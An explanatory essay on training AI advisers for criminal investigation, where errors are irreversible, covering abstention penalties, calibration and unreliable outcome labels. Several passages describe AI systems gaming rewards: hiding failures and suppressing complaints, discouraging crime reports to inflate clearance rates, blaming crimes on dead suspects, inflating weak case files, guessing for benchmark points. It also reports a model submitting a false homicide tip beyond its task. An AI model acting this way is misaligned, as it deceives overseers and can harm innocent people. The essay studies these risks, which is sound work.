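# Training AI for tasks where failed attempts are unacceptable

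## Why some tasks cannot be learned by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an AI system learns by trial and error. The system takes actions, a program or a person scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. Researchers used it to build programs that matched or beat strong human players at Go, chess and poker, and developers now use it to improve the mathematics and programming of language models, the systems behind chatbots. A failed attempt at any of these tasks has almost no consequences. For example, a program that loses a game of Go can start another.

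A mistake by an AI system that steers a criminal investigation may help to jail an innocent person, and a mistake by one that drives a car or doses a patient may kill someone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls such errors catastrophes, meaning errors that no later good performance can make up for. They are a problem for developers because the usual training method teaches a system what to avoid largely by letting it make mistakes first.

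### One turn of the loop

Suppose an AI system advises a detective on a burglary. The situation is the case file on a given morning. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In this simplified example, it can either recommend arresting the main suspect or wait for more evidence. Once the consequences are known, someone scores the action. TNW (2022) gives the example of a self-driving system that gets −1 for hitting a wall and +1 for safely passing another car. In the burglary case, a wrongful arrest could score −1. A training program then adjusts the policy so that well-scored actions become more likely in similar situations and badly scored ones less likely.

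A policy gradient is a common update rule. In this example, p is the chance that the policy recommends the arrest, and d is the strength of its preference for waiting, with p = 1/(1 + e^d). An undecided system starts with d = 0 and p = 50%. With a step size of 1, each wrongful arrest raises d by 2(1 − p), so p falls to 27% after the first wrongful arrest, 8% after the second and 1.3% after the third, but it never quite reaches zero. Developers normally use much smaller steps, so the same improvement takes more failures.

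Before the first wrongful arrest, the system gets no feedback showing that arrest is the worse choice. A good score for waiting would also make it less likely to choose arrest, but the effect would be the same if the suspect were guilty and the arrest overdue. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that a learner without prior knowledge will not avoid a catastrophic action unless it has tried that action or a similar one. The paper limits this claim to "model-free" learning, in which the system has no internal model for predicting consequences, and acknowledges that systems with such a model have some advantage.

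The qualification about prior knowledge matters more now than it did in 2017. A language model has already learned from a lot of text about wrongful arrests before its reinforcement learning begins, so it would hardly start at 50%. Saunders and colleagues consider a related case, a system that first imitates human demonstrations. They expect it to be much safer than one that starts at random, but still not safe enough. Any difference between the human's behaviour and the learned copy can produce an unsafe action, and further trial-and-error training can introduce catastrophic behaviour.

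Trial and error also requires taking some actions that look unpromising, because a system that always repeats the best action it has found so far never finds a better one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that common exploration methods either choose actions at random or view untried actions optimistically, so they make no attempt to avoid danger. Designers can forbid the dangers they foresee. For the others, *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) proposes keeping a growing database of catastrophic actions and checking every later policy against it before deployment. But an unforeseen catastrophe still has to happen once before it enters the database. That may be acceptable for a fleet of delivery robots, but not for a system whose first serious mistake could help imprison someone.

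A very large penalty may not eliminate unacceptable failures either. Saunders and colleagues trained programs on three Atari video games and, in one condition, punished outcomes they had defined as catastrophic without preventing them. In two of the games, the penalty was larger than any reward the program could earn. Unsupervised programs caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Punished programs caused far fewer, but in no game did the rate seem to be heading for zero. The researchers found that the Pong program kept forgetting how bad a catastrophe was and had to cause one every so often to relearn it. These were small networks playing old games, and a modern system may forget less.

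### The case for learning from real outcomes

One way to train a general-purpose AI system would be to have it work on real problems, including criminal investigations, and give it an outcome score, a number that depends on the result of each attempt. In a burglary investigation, for example, it might get a point for finding the burglar. The alternative is process feedback, a judgement of the steps taken, made without waiting for the result. A senior officer who reads the system's log and objects that nothing in the file justified a search is giving process feedback.

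*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the nearest published argument for such a scheme, though criminal justice is not among its examples. Part of the argument is that language models were built on human writing and judgements, and that the useful part of this material is running out in mathematics, coding and science. Experience has no such limit, because a system can generate new and harder experience as it gets stronger. The paper cites AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, and went on to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

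Silver and Sutton also object to what they call human prejudgement, which is close to process feedback. An expert who rates advice before anyone has followed it can reward only what the expert already thinks is good, so the system cannot discover a better strategy that the expert underrates. They suggest that a system trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, and that people got past such ideas by making hypotheses and testing them against the world. They would therefore take rewards from the environment, such as a resting heart rate, an exam result or a measured level of carbon dioxide. The argument has some force in policing, because some of detectives' doctrines are mistaken and a system trained to satisfy detectives would learn those too.

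Silver and Sutton accept that experiential learning will increase certain safety risks, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act alone for long periods. But they also see safety benefits. A system that keeps learning could recognise that it was causing distress and change its behaviour, and a badly chosen reward could be improved by trial and error. In their version of a well-known thought experiment, signs of human concern lead to a change in a paperclip-making AI's reward before it has consumed all of the Earth's resources. This depends on the concern arriving in time, which it might when damage builds up gradually, but a wrongful arrest has already done harm by the time anyone objects.

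AlphaProof is also a convenient example because its failed proofs hurt nobody and the proving system could check its proofs reliably. Investigations have neither advantage. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a simulated city built to test language models on detective work. It observes that real deployments lack the ground truth needed to score a model's conclusions, meaning what actually happened rather than what a record or verdict says.

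The wider programme is nevertheless being put into practice. Fortune (2026) reported that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London. The chip maker NVIDIA, which is working with the company on training infrastructure, describes a system that must "act, observe, score and update continuously". NVIDIA expects such models to learn through simulation as well as experience, so even this programme does not rely on real attempts alone.

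### The Heaven or Hell problem

Plaut and colleagues use a small puzzle, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, to show why no learning method can guarantee that it will avoid failures without help. A learner must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the learner can observe tells them apart.

Suppose Heaven gives 1 point per step and Hell gives 0, over T steps, in two worlds that differ only in which action leads to which place. The learner has seen nothing of either world before it chooses, so it picks the first action with the same probability q in both. If the first action leads to Heaven, the learner falls short of a perfect player by (1 − q)T points on average. If it leads to Hell, the average shortfall is qT. The two shortfalls add up to T, so one of them is at least T/2 whatever the value of q. Learning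 theorists call this shortfall regret, and a good method's regret per step shrinks towards zero as T grows, but in one of these worlds it stays at 1/2 or more however large T is.

A learner cannot restore the guarantee by refusing to choose. Suppose there is a third action, waiting, that earns half a point per step. A learner that always waits is certain to avoid Hell, but in either world it scores T/2 points less than the best policy over T steps. That loss may well be acceptable when the alternative is a wrongful arrest, but guilty people go free, and somebody has to decide how much that matters.

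Most earlier theoretical work avoids the problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any error, for instance because somebody periodically returns it to the start. Some of this work makes the assumption less obviously, by judging the learner only on how well it acts from its current situation, however it got there. Plaut and colleagues note that a learner in Hell would succeed by that standard, since no action there would do any better. Other researchers give the learner prior knowledge, such as an exact list of the catastrophic actions or a policy that they know to be safe. Plaut and colleagues instead rely on a mentor, whom the learner can ask what to do before it acts.

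The puzzle is a worst case. A real adviser on a burglary always has more information, because it has a case file and whatever it learned from text. The argument rules out a safety guarantee based on trial and error alone, but it leaves open whether an AI system can investigate crimes safely. Anyone who claims that such a system is safe should be able to say what else supports the claim.

### Low stakes and high stakes

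Most commercial machine learning can rely on trial and error. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), distinguishes low-stakes from high-stakes settings, which helps explain why. A setting is low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses amount to much. In a high-stakes setting, a single bad decision can cause unacceptable harm.

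The two conditions can be stated formally. Let ρ be the largest difference that one decision can make to the value of everything that follows, k the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is a total value within roughly ρk√T of what a well-behaved system would have achieved. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the permitted loss per decision shrinks as the system stays in use. With 10,000 decisions and a delay of 10, the permitted loss is 1,000ρ, ignoring the constant factor that the formula leaves open. If the worst decision wastes a minute of somebody's time, this averages six seconds per decision, but if it sends an innocent person to prison for a year, the permitted total is 1,000 years of wrongful imprisonment.

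Drafting an email is low-stakes as long as a person reads the draft before it goes out. Ordering an arrest is high-stakes because a wrongful arrest does great harm and the error may take years to discover, if it is ever discovered. Ranking leads for a detective is harder to classify. If the top lead goes nowhere, the detective loses an afternoon and tries the next one. But a ranking that is slightly biased against one neighbourhood, day after day, does harm that no single decision reveals, and the detective may never follow the lead to the real culprit if it is ranked low. I would be reluctant to treat this task as low-stakes unless somebody regularly checked the low-ranked leads.

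According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), most research fields can correct errors that slip through at first, because later work or the behaviour of real systems often reveals them. Alignment research lacks safe feedback loops of this kind. An over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone caught the mistake.

### Harm in training, in testing and in use

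Developers can remove the danger from one stage of a system's life without removing it from others. Training is the easiest stage to make harmless. The essay *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* imagines an AI that is good at making money and must learn to do so without committing crimes. Its trainers simulate a thousand money-making schemes, so any crimes that occur in them have no victims.

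When the only conclusive test of a system is to use it for real, testing carries the same danger as the task itself. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the Alignment Team of the UK's AI Security Institute, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" and describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a failure may be discovered only after a patient has died. Testing the drug in a petri dish harms nobody, but the results may not match what happens in a body. Tests of trading can move more gradually from safe to direct, starting with a virtual wallet, then a real one, then the valuation of a whole company. Criminal investigation requires a larger jump, because a test on closed cases harms nobody, but the most direct test lets the system's advice decide whom the police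 arrest.

Errors can also cause harm once a system is in use. Plaut and colleagues concede that a developer could train a system entirely in a laboratory where every error is recoverable, but they argue that a sufficiently general system will inevitably meet new situations after deployment, and models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Some systems also keep learning while in use. Silver and Sutton advocate this, and Brown (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, a talk from the AI company Prime Intellect, treats the records of agents at work as a source of training signal. Such systems learn from live cases, so the harms of exploration again fall on real people.

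A developer who cannot allow real failures can still correct a system in other ways. The simplest is to change the scoring to penalize a serious error far more than an admission that the evidence is insufficient. Old criminal cases can provide practice and tests, to the extent that anyone has established what really happened. In a simulated case, the designer knows the truth and nobody gets hurt, but the developer must then check whether success carries over to real cases. Records of past human decisions can also be used for training and evaluation. Human reviewers can judge the system's steps instead of the outcome, and later the system can start to act on live cases while a person stands ready to step in. Before wider use, someone has to estimate how rare the remaining serious failures are, and expand the system's role in stages as the evidence allows.

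## Setting the price of an error and the reward for abstaining

A bad score discourages a serious error only if the system has an alternative to making it. The usual alternative is to abstain, which means declining to answer or act because the evidence is insufficient. Suppose the adviser on the burglary must either name a culprit or abstain. It gets +1 for naming the right person, 0 for abstaining and −c for naming the wrong person, where c is the penalty for an error.

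If the system's candidate is guilty with probability p, naming them earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. Abstaining earns nothing, so naming someone gives a higher expected score only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when c is 1, 90% when c is 9 and 99% when c is 99. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to Chow's work of 1970.

At a price of 9, a system that knew p exactly and followed the rule would be right at least 90% of the time when it gave a name, because it would give one only when p met that threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives this result but warns that it describes an ideal. A real model may misjudge p, and training may not teach it to follow the rule perfectly.

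Even when a failure is unacceptable, the developer has to choose a finite penalty or a limit on errors. With an infinite penalty, any answer that isn't certain to be correct has an expected score of minus infinity, while abstaining scores 0. No real case file makes guilt completely certain, so the best policy would be never to name anyone, and the system would be useless.

Very high finite penalties cause a milder problem. During training, an occasional score of −99 can outweigh all the others and make the updates erratic. To prevent this, He and colleagues multiply all the scores for a given threshold by the same number. For example, multiplying scores of +1, 0 and −99 by 0.01 gives +0.01, 0 and −0.99, which keeps the threshold at 99%.

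### Limiting errors instead of pricing them

Developers can use a constrained objective instead of a penalty for errors, maximising the expected reward while keeping the expected harm below a bound B. In the burglary example, the reward could be the number of culprits correctly named in a year and the harm the number of innocent people named.

Suppose the police have 1,000 burglary files. The system's best candidate is guilty with probability 99% in 200 of them, 95% in 300 and 80% in the other 500. At a price of 9 per error, the system names someone in the first two groups, and on average it gets 483 right and 17 wrong. If a limit of five expected errors replaces the price, the system can name someone in all 200 of the 99% files, with two expected errors, but in only 60 of the 95% files, with three more. It then gets 255 right on average. The limit results in 228 fewer correct names and 12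 fewer wrong ones, or 19 correct names lost for each error avoided, so at the margin it has the same effect as a price of 19.

The two methods give different results when circumstances change. If the caseload triples with the same mix of files, the system with a price of 9 makes 51 errors instead of 17. The system with the limit still makes five, but it reaches the limit before it has dealt with all the 99% files, so the implied price rises to 99. A price keeps the value of an error fixed while the number of errors varies, and a limit does the reverse. A limit is probably easier to explain to the public, but a limit of zero would again make the system abstain every time, and any other limit applies only to the average number of errors. If the errors are independent, a system that averages five a year will make eight or more in about one year out of eight.

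*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains language models to answer as many questions as possible without exceeding a level of risk that the user chooses. The method calculates the abstention threshold from a whole set of questions and answers, then uses that threshold to reward the model's confidence scores.

### Choosing a price in criminal justice

Lawyers have long discussed how bad it is to convict an innocent person. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If convicting an innocent person is exactly ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, c is 10 and the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%. Benjamin Franklin put the number of guilty persons at a hundred, which raises the threshold to about 99%.

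A court that convicts only when guilt is at least 91% likely may free more or fewer than ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts, as *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) points out. If a hundred defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty, the court convicts them all, including about five innocent people, and frees nobody who is guilty. If each is 90% likely to be guilty, it acquits them all, including about ninety guilty people. The ratio depends on the strength of the cases that reach court, so a developer who wants a particular number of errors needs both a threshold and an estimate of how strong the cases will be.

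Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) find it curious that courts avoid defining reasonable doubt but readily endorse exact ratios like Blackstone's. Still, judges seem to have fairly stable numbers in mind. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* describes a survey that asked American trial judges to place six legal standards on a scale from 0 to 100%. Their answers for reasonable doubt were very close to judges' answers in surveys from the late 1960s and early 1970s.

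Most of an AI adviser's work would come well before a verdict, when the law requires less evidence. In the United States, a detective can follow up a lead on a hunch, but an arrest requires probable cause and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The formula also works backwards, so a threshold of t implies a price of t/(1 − t). A detective who follows any lead with at least a 5% chance of being right is setting the price of a wasted afternoon at one nineteenth of the value of a good lead. An officer who arrests anyone with at least a 50% chance of being guilty is treating a wrongful arrest as no worse than missing a rightful one.

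The developer should base the price of an error on the decision that the system influences. An error in a list of leads can have a low price if detectives check each lead independently, but it should have the price of a mistaken arrest if they tend to arrest whoever is at the top.

So far, abstaining has scored 0, but an unsolved burglary leaves a victim without redress and a burglar free. Let u be the penalty for leaving the crime unsolved. A wrong answer also incurs this penalty, because the real burglar is still free, so the scores become +1 for a right answer, −u for abstaining and −(c + u) for a wrong answer. The confidence threshold for answering falls to c/(1 + c + u). With c = 10, it is 83% when u = 1 and 62.5% when u = 5. The higher value of u might suit a violent offender who is likely to strike again.

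Most legal systems officially make no such adjustment and apply the same standard of proof to drug possession as to murder. Ross (2024), in an introduction to the philosophy of legal proof, discusses whether the standard should vary. If a developer raised u for the most dangerous crimes without also raising c, the system would accuse people on weaker evidence when the sentences were longest.

Many people will object that no single number can represent these harms. Wrongful imprisonment and an unsolved rape are different kinds of wrong and happen to different people. Some legal scholars also think that the burden of proof rests on something more basic than weighing harms. The Proof Paradox, which Ross discusses, gives this objection some support. In a standard version, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard join a riot, and nobody can tell who held back. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty,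 well above Blackstone's threshold, yet few people would convict one of them on that basis. An AI adviser could similarly reach 91% by combining a suspect's address with a criminal record.

Any threshold implies a price for errors, even if nobody has written it down. Pi and colleagues apply this reasoning to the courts by calculating standards of proof from the ratios that judges quote, and they want jury instructions to state a percentage. I think this shows that a developer can't avoid choosing a price, but the price need not be the only consideration. A developer can also forbid accusations based on statistics alone and set separate limits for wrongful arrests and unsolved crimes.

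An adviser with a weak lead can pass it on and label it as weak, instead of making an accusation or staying silent. This is a milder version of a framework that Teichman (2018) describes, in which weaker proof of guilt leads to a smaller punishment instead of an acquittal. That idea is troubling for criminal sentences, but the milder version suits an adviser.

### Why ordinary marking rewards guessing

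Developers usually test language models under a much cruder scheme. A right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. The penalty for an error and the threshold are then both zero, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam that gives no marks for a blank. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Even a random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, so the usual scoring favors guessing one over abstaining.

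Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at best. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Developers compete on these scores, so the researchers doubt that adding a few tests for false statements would change much. They want the main benchmarks to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, the same penalty as before. The deduction is 1 point at 50%, 3 at 75% (the paper gives 2, apparently a mistake) and 9 at 90%.

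"Why Language Models Hallucinate" says that the penalty for an error would ideally reflect the real harm, but that this is impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the application and the user. The developer of an AI that advises detectives knows both, so matching the penalty to the harm is much easier.

### Making the probabilities honest

The threshold is only useful if the system can estimate p. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the suspects it names with 70% confidence are guilty. Suppose a system reports 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. At a price of 9, it calculates an expected score of 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 points per name, so it names the suspect. Its actual average is 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2 points. In a hundred such files, it accuses thirty innocent people when its developer expected five.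 Raising the price to 15 would not prevent these accusations, because 95% is still above the new threshold.

Developers can train a system to state honest probabilities by using a proper scoring rule. *ConfTuner* (2025) explains that such a rule encourages estimates that match the true chance of being correct. One example is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the stated probability, y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. If a suspect is guilty with probability 70%, then:

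- stating 70% gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21;
- stating 95% gives 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.2725;
- stating 50% gives 0.25.

If a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being correct, its average squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. Overstating and understating confidence both make the score worse.

*SanSi* (2026) notes that a model earns the most from ordinary right-or-wrong rewards by putting all its probability on one option, so these rewards train the answer but not the probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) observes that this kind of training often makes calibration worse. In its method, the model gives an answer and a confidence, and its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its confidence.

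*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the confidence penalty must have an upper limit. With the Brier score, an honest model with probability p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which is never negative. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no limit. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average under it, so the model could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence, which earns 0.

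Calibration alone is not enough. A system that assigns every suspect a 70% probability of guilt is perfectly calibrated if 70% of them are guilty, but it cannot separate the strong cases from the weak ones. With a penalty of 9 for an error, it would always abstain.

### Training a system to respond to the price

Simply telling a model the penalty for an error has worked poorly, at least with small models. Moon tested 12 versions of openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on factual questions, stating a threshold in each prompt. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained 20% of the time. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A model that often abstains may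 therefore be responding to the prompt's wording rather than the threshold. Larger models may do better. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

Earlier attempts to train one model to follow different thresholds also failed, and He and colleagues trace this largely to a detail of the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO samples several responses to the same question and rewards each one according to how far it scores above or below the group's average. The usual version then divides that difference by the spread of the group's scores. If four of eight responses are wrong and four abstain, a penalty of 1 per error puts the abstentions 0.5 above average and the errors 0.5 below. A penalty of 9 makes both differences 4.5. Dividing by the spread gives +1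 and −1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. Groups that also contain right answers preserve some information about the penalty, but they were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division and trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with prompts that stated thresholds between 0 and 90%. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Their larger model, with 30 billion parameters, met most targets in mathematics but did badly on SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts. It got only 8% right when it had to answer every question, and when it could abstain, its accuracy still fell short of the stated target by an average of 37 percentage points. This is worrying for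 detective work, where a system most needs to recognise when it lacks the relevant facts.

A high price for errors can also stop a system from learning. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on school mathematics. It started out right on about 70% of the problems it answered, so answering broke even at a price of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. The model never collapsed, meaning it never ended up answering 20% of the problems or fewer, in runs with a price below that level. At a high enough price, it collapsed in every run. They describe training as a race between getting better at a task and giving up on it. A model that stops answering too early produces no more attempts to learn from.

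One remedy is to reward attempts generously at first and tighten the terms once the model has improved. In a test on logic problems, an easy verdict that always earned a fixed reward took the place of abstention. When the strict terms applied from the start, the model's rate of honest verdicts fell to between 4% and 15%, and was at most 47% by the end of training. When the generous phase came first, the rate stayed at 67% or more. A detective's adviser would make many lightly penalized errors during the generous phase, so that phase has to take place where those errors cannot affect a real suspect.

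Trained caution can also be fragile. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain according to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the model answered only 1% of questions, but it answered at least 93% when "Keep your reply to a few words" was added to the prompt.

A developer can have a separate program apply the threshold instead of leaving the decision to the model. Moon asked each model for the probability that its answer was right, corrected that probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the corrected figure reached the threshold. On average, this released 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the correction did not always carry over to new material. When Moon fitted it on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another with a 75% threshold, the results were worse than if the models had always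 abstained. A correction fitted on solved burglaries could fail in the same way on frauds, and fitting one requires cases in which the culprit is known.

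## What real criminal cases can and cannot teach

To score the adviser on real burglaries, a developer would need to know who committed each one. Police and courts only have records of arrests, charges and verdicts. An outcome score for criminal investigation would have to use one of these, and any such score can reward a system for naming the wrong person.

### What would the outcome score be?

Arrests would give the fastest score, since police can make one within hours of the system's advice, but a false match that led to an arrest would count as a success because nobody would have tested the accusation yet. In September 2023, a face-recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, reported a "100% match" between Jason Killinger, a truck driver, and a man the casino had banned. According to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*, police held Killinger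 for about 11 hours before accepting that he was someone else and releasing him without charges.

American police departments often judge themselves by their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes they count as solved. Under the FBI's rules, police clear a crime when they arrest someone, charge them and hand the case over for prosecution. A later acquittal does not undo the clearance. Police can also clear a crime by "exceptional means" if they have identified a suspect but cannot make the arrest, for instance because the suspect has died. The rules require enough evidence to support a charge, but no court examines it. An AI system rewarded for each clearance could therefore score well by blaming old burglaries on dead burglars, whether or not they committed them.

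Scoring by clearance would also give an AI that advises burglary investigators no positive score on most cases, however good its advice was. According to the FBI, police cleared about half of murders in 2022, a share that has since risen, but only 12% of property crimes.

A charge adds a prosecutor's judgement, but the prosecutor relies largely on what the police put in the file. In March 2025, a Kentucky grand jury indicted Alain Vizcay Osorio over a fraudulent check, although he had been at work in Nebraska when somebody presented it. If an AI system also helps to write the file, it can raise its score by making a weak case look strong.

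A conviction should be more reliable, because the defence has had a chance to answer. However, most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so no trial tests the evidence, and an innocent person in jail may plead guilty to get out sooner. Trials also miss simple errors. *Police Mix Up Usernames, Man Spends 18 Months in Prison* (Brown, 2026) describes how police in Wisconsin looked for a man who had exchanged sexual messages with a child, using an account with two consecutive underscores in its username. They requested the account details for a similar name with a single underscore, which belonged to Brandon Klayme, a Canadian. Police in Halifax seized his devices in 2020 and found nothing to connect him with the girl, but they charged him and a court convicted him. An appeal court acquitted him in July 2026, after he had served his 18 months. For years before the acquittal, a system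 scored on convictions would have learned from this case as a success.

The developer would eventually have corrected Klayme's score by waiting for the appeal, but appeal courts mostly ask whether the trial was fair and seldom reconsider whether the defendant committed the crime. Brandon Garrett's *Judging Innocence* (2008) traced the appeals of the first 200 people whom DNA tests cleared in the United States. Among the 133 whose cases produced written decisions, courts had reversed about one conviction in seven before the DNA results arrived. Outside death-penalty cases, these innocent prisoners won reversals about as rarely as a matched group of other prisoners. A conviction that survives an appeal is therefore only slightly better evidence of guilt than the original verdict.

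Good detective work would raise all of these numbers, so they look like reasonable scores, but other things would raise them too. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Christiano contrasts reducing reported crimes with actually preventing crime. The first is easier to measure, and a police force can achieve it by making crimes harder to report. He expects that AI systems trained to reduce complaints would eventually do so by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. The clearance rate can also improve without better policing. If police solve 12 of 100 recorded burglaries, the rate is 12%. If an AI system that handles calls persuades 40 of the victims with hopeless cases not to file a report, only 60 burglaries are recorded, and the rate rises to 20% without the police solving any more of them.

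### How often verdicts are wrong

Nobody can count wrongful convictions directly, because courts don't convict defendants they recognise as innocent. The best-known estimate comes from Samuel Gross and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death*. They studied American death sentences because lawyers and courts examine these cases more thoroughly than any others, so innocent defendants are more likely to be identified. Of the 7,482 people sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004, 117 (1.6%) had been exonerated by the end of 2004.

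That percentage is too low, because many of the sentences were recent and more than a third of the prisoners had left death row for an ordinary prison term. Most of the effort to find errors stops once a prisoner no longer faces execution. Gross and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early.

For example, suppose 100 people receive death sentences and courts exonerate two of them in the first decade. At the end of that decade, 49 of the others move to ordinary prison terms, leaving 49 on death row. In the second decade, courts exonerate one of those 49. A simple count gives an exoneration rate of 3%. But for someone who is not moved off death row, the chance of not being exonerated in either decade is 98/100 × 48/49, or 96%, so the estimated exoneration rate is 4%.

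The real data gave an estimate of 4.1%, with a margin of error from 2.8% to 5.2%. Gross and colleagues regard it as conservative, partly because some innocent prisoners never prove their innocence even under this much scrutiny. The estimate is of little use for judging burglary cases, because police face different pressure in murder investigations and have different evidence available. Nobody has comparable data for lesser crimes, because few lawyers will spend ten years contesting a six-month sentence.

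Even a 4% error rate would be a serious problem for training. Suppose a developer scores systems on whether they agree with the verdict in 100 old cases, and four of the verdicts are wrong. A system that was always right would score 96. A system that had learned to repeat the courts' mistakes, for instance by trusting any confident eyewitness, could score 100, and the developer would then deploy it instead of the accurate one.

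The errors that do come to light take a long time to surface. The National Registry of Exonerations, an American database run by several universities, had recorded more than 3,600 exonerations since 1989 by the end of 2024. The 147 people it listed for 2024 had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison. An AI adviser that handles 1,000 files a year would work through about 13,500 in that time before a correction reached its training data. Christiano's low-stakes setting requires retraining to correct the model before the losses matter, which is not possible with delays this long.

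Mistakes can go unnoticed for months even when they are in a developer's own logs. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders, claiming that it might have information, although nobody had meant it to work on a murder case. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later.

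### Outcomes that nobody observes

Verdicts also cover only some of the people police consider. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, examines this gap in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. Investigations have the same gap, because police rarely learn whether a suspect they dropped was guilty.

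The gap is most harmful when people based their decisions on something the data omit. Suppose 100 suspects have files that look identical to the software, each with an old burglary conviction and no alibi. Detectives interview all of them and pursue the 40 who seem evasive, of whom 30 are guilty. They drop the other 60, of whom six are guilty, but nobody discovers that. A system trained on the pursued cases will estimate a 75% chance of guilt for such a file, when the true figure is 36%. If it then recommends arresting all such suspects, its developer will expect 25 wrongful arrests per 100, but there will be 64.

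Collecting a million files in the same way would give the same wrong answer. Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solve this problem by comparing lenient judges with stricter ones. If cases reach judges roughly at random, the most lenient judge releases some defendants whom others would have jailed, and researchers can see how those defendants behave. But detectives do not receive suspects at random, and police should not arrest more people just to complete a dataset.

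When a system's advice also determines which new data police collect, its errors can sustain themselves. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses software that sends patrols wherever earlier records show the most crime. Suppose a northern and a southern neighbourhood have the same amount of crime, and half the patrols in each find an incident. For historical reasons, the records show 60 incidents in the north and 40 in the south. If the software divides the next 100 patrols in proportion, the 60 in the north find 30 incidents and the 40 in the south find 20. The records now show 90 and 60, so the north still appears to have 60% of the crime, and no number of further patrols should be expected to correct this.

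The result is worse if the software sends every patrol to the neighbourhood with the longer record. The north's record then grows from 60 incidents to 110 and then 160, while the south's stays at 40 because no patrols go there. The proportional method can also exaggerate small real differences. If northern patrols find incidents on 50% of visits and southern patrols on 40%, it will eventually send almost every patrol north.

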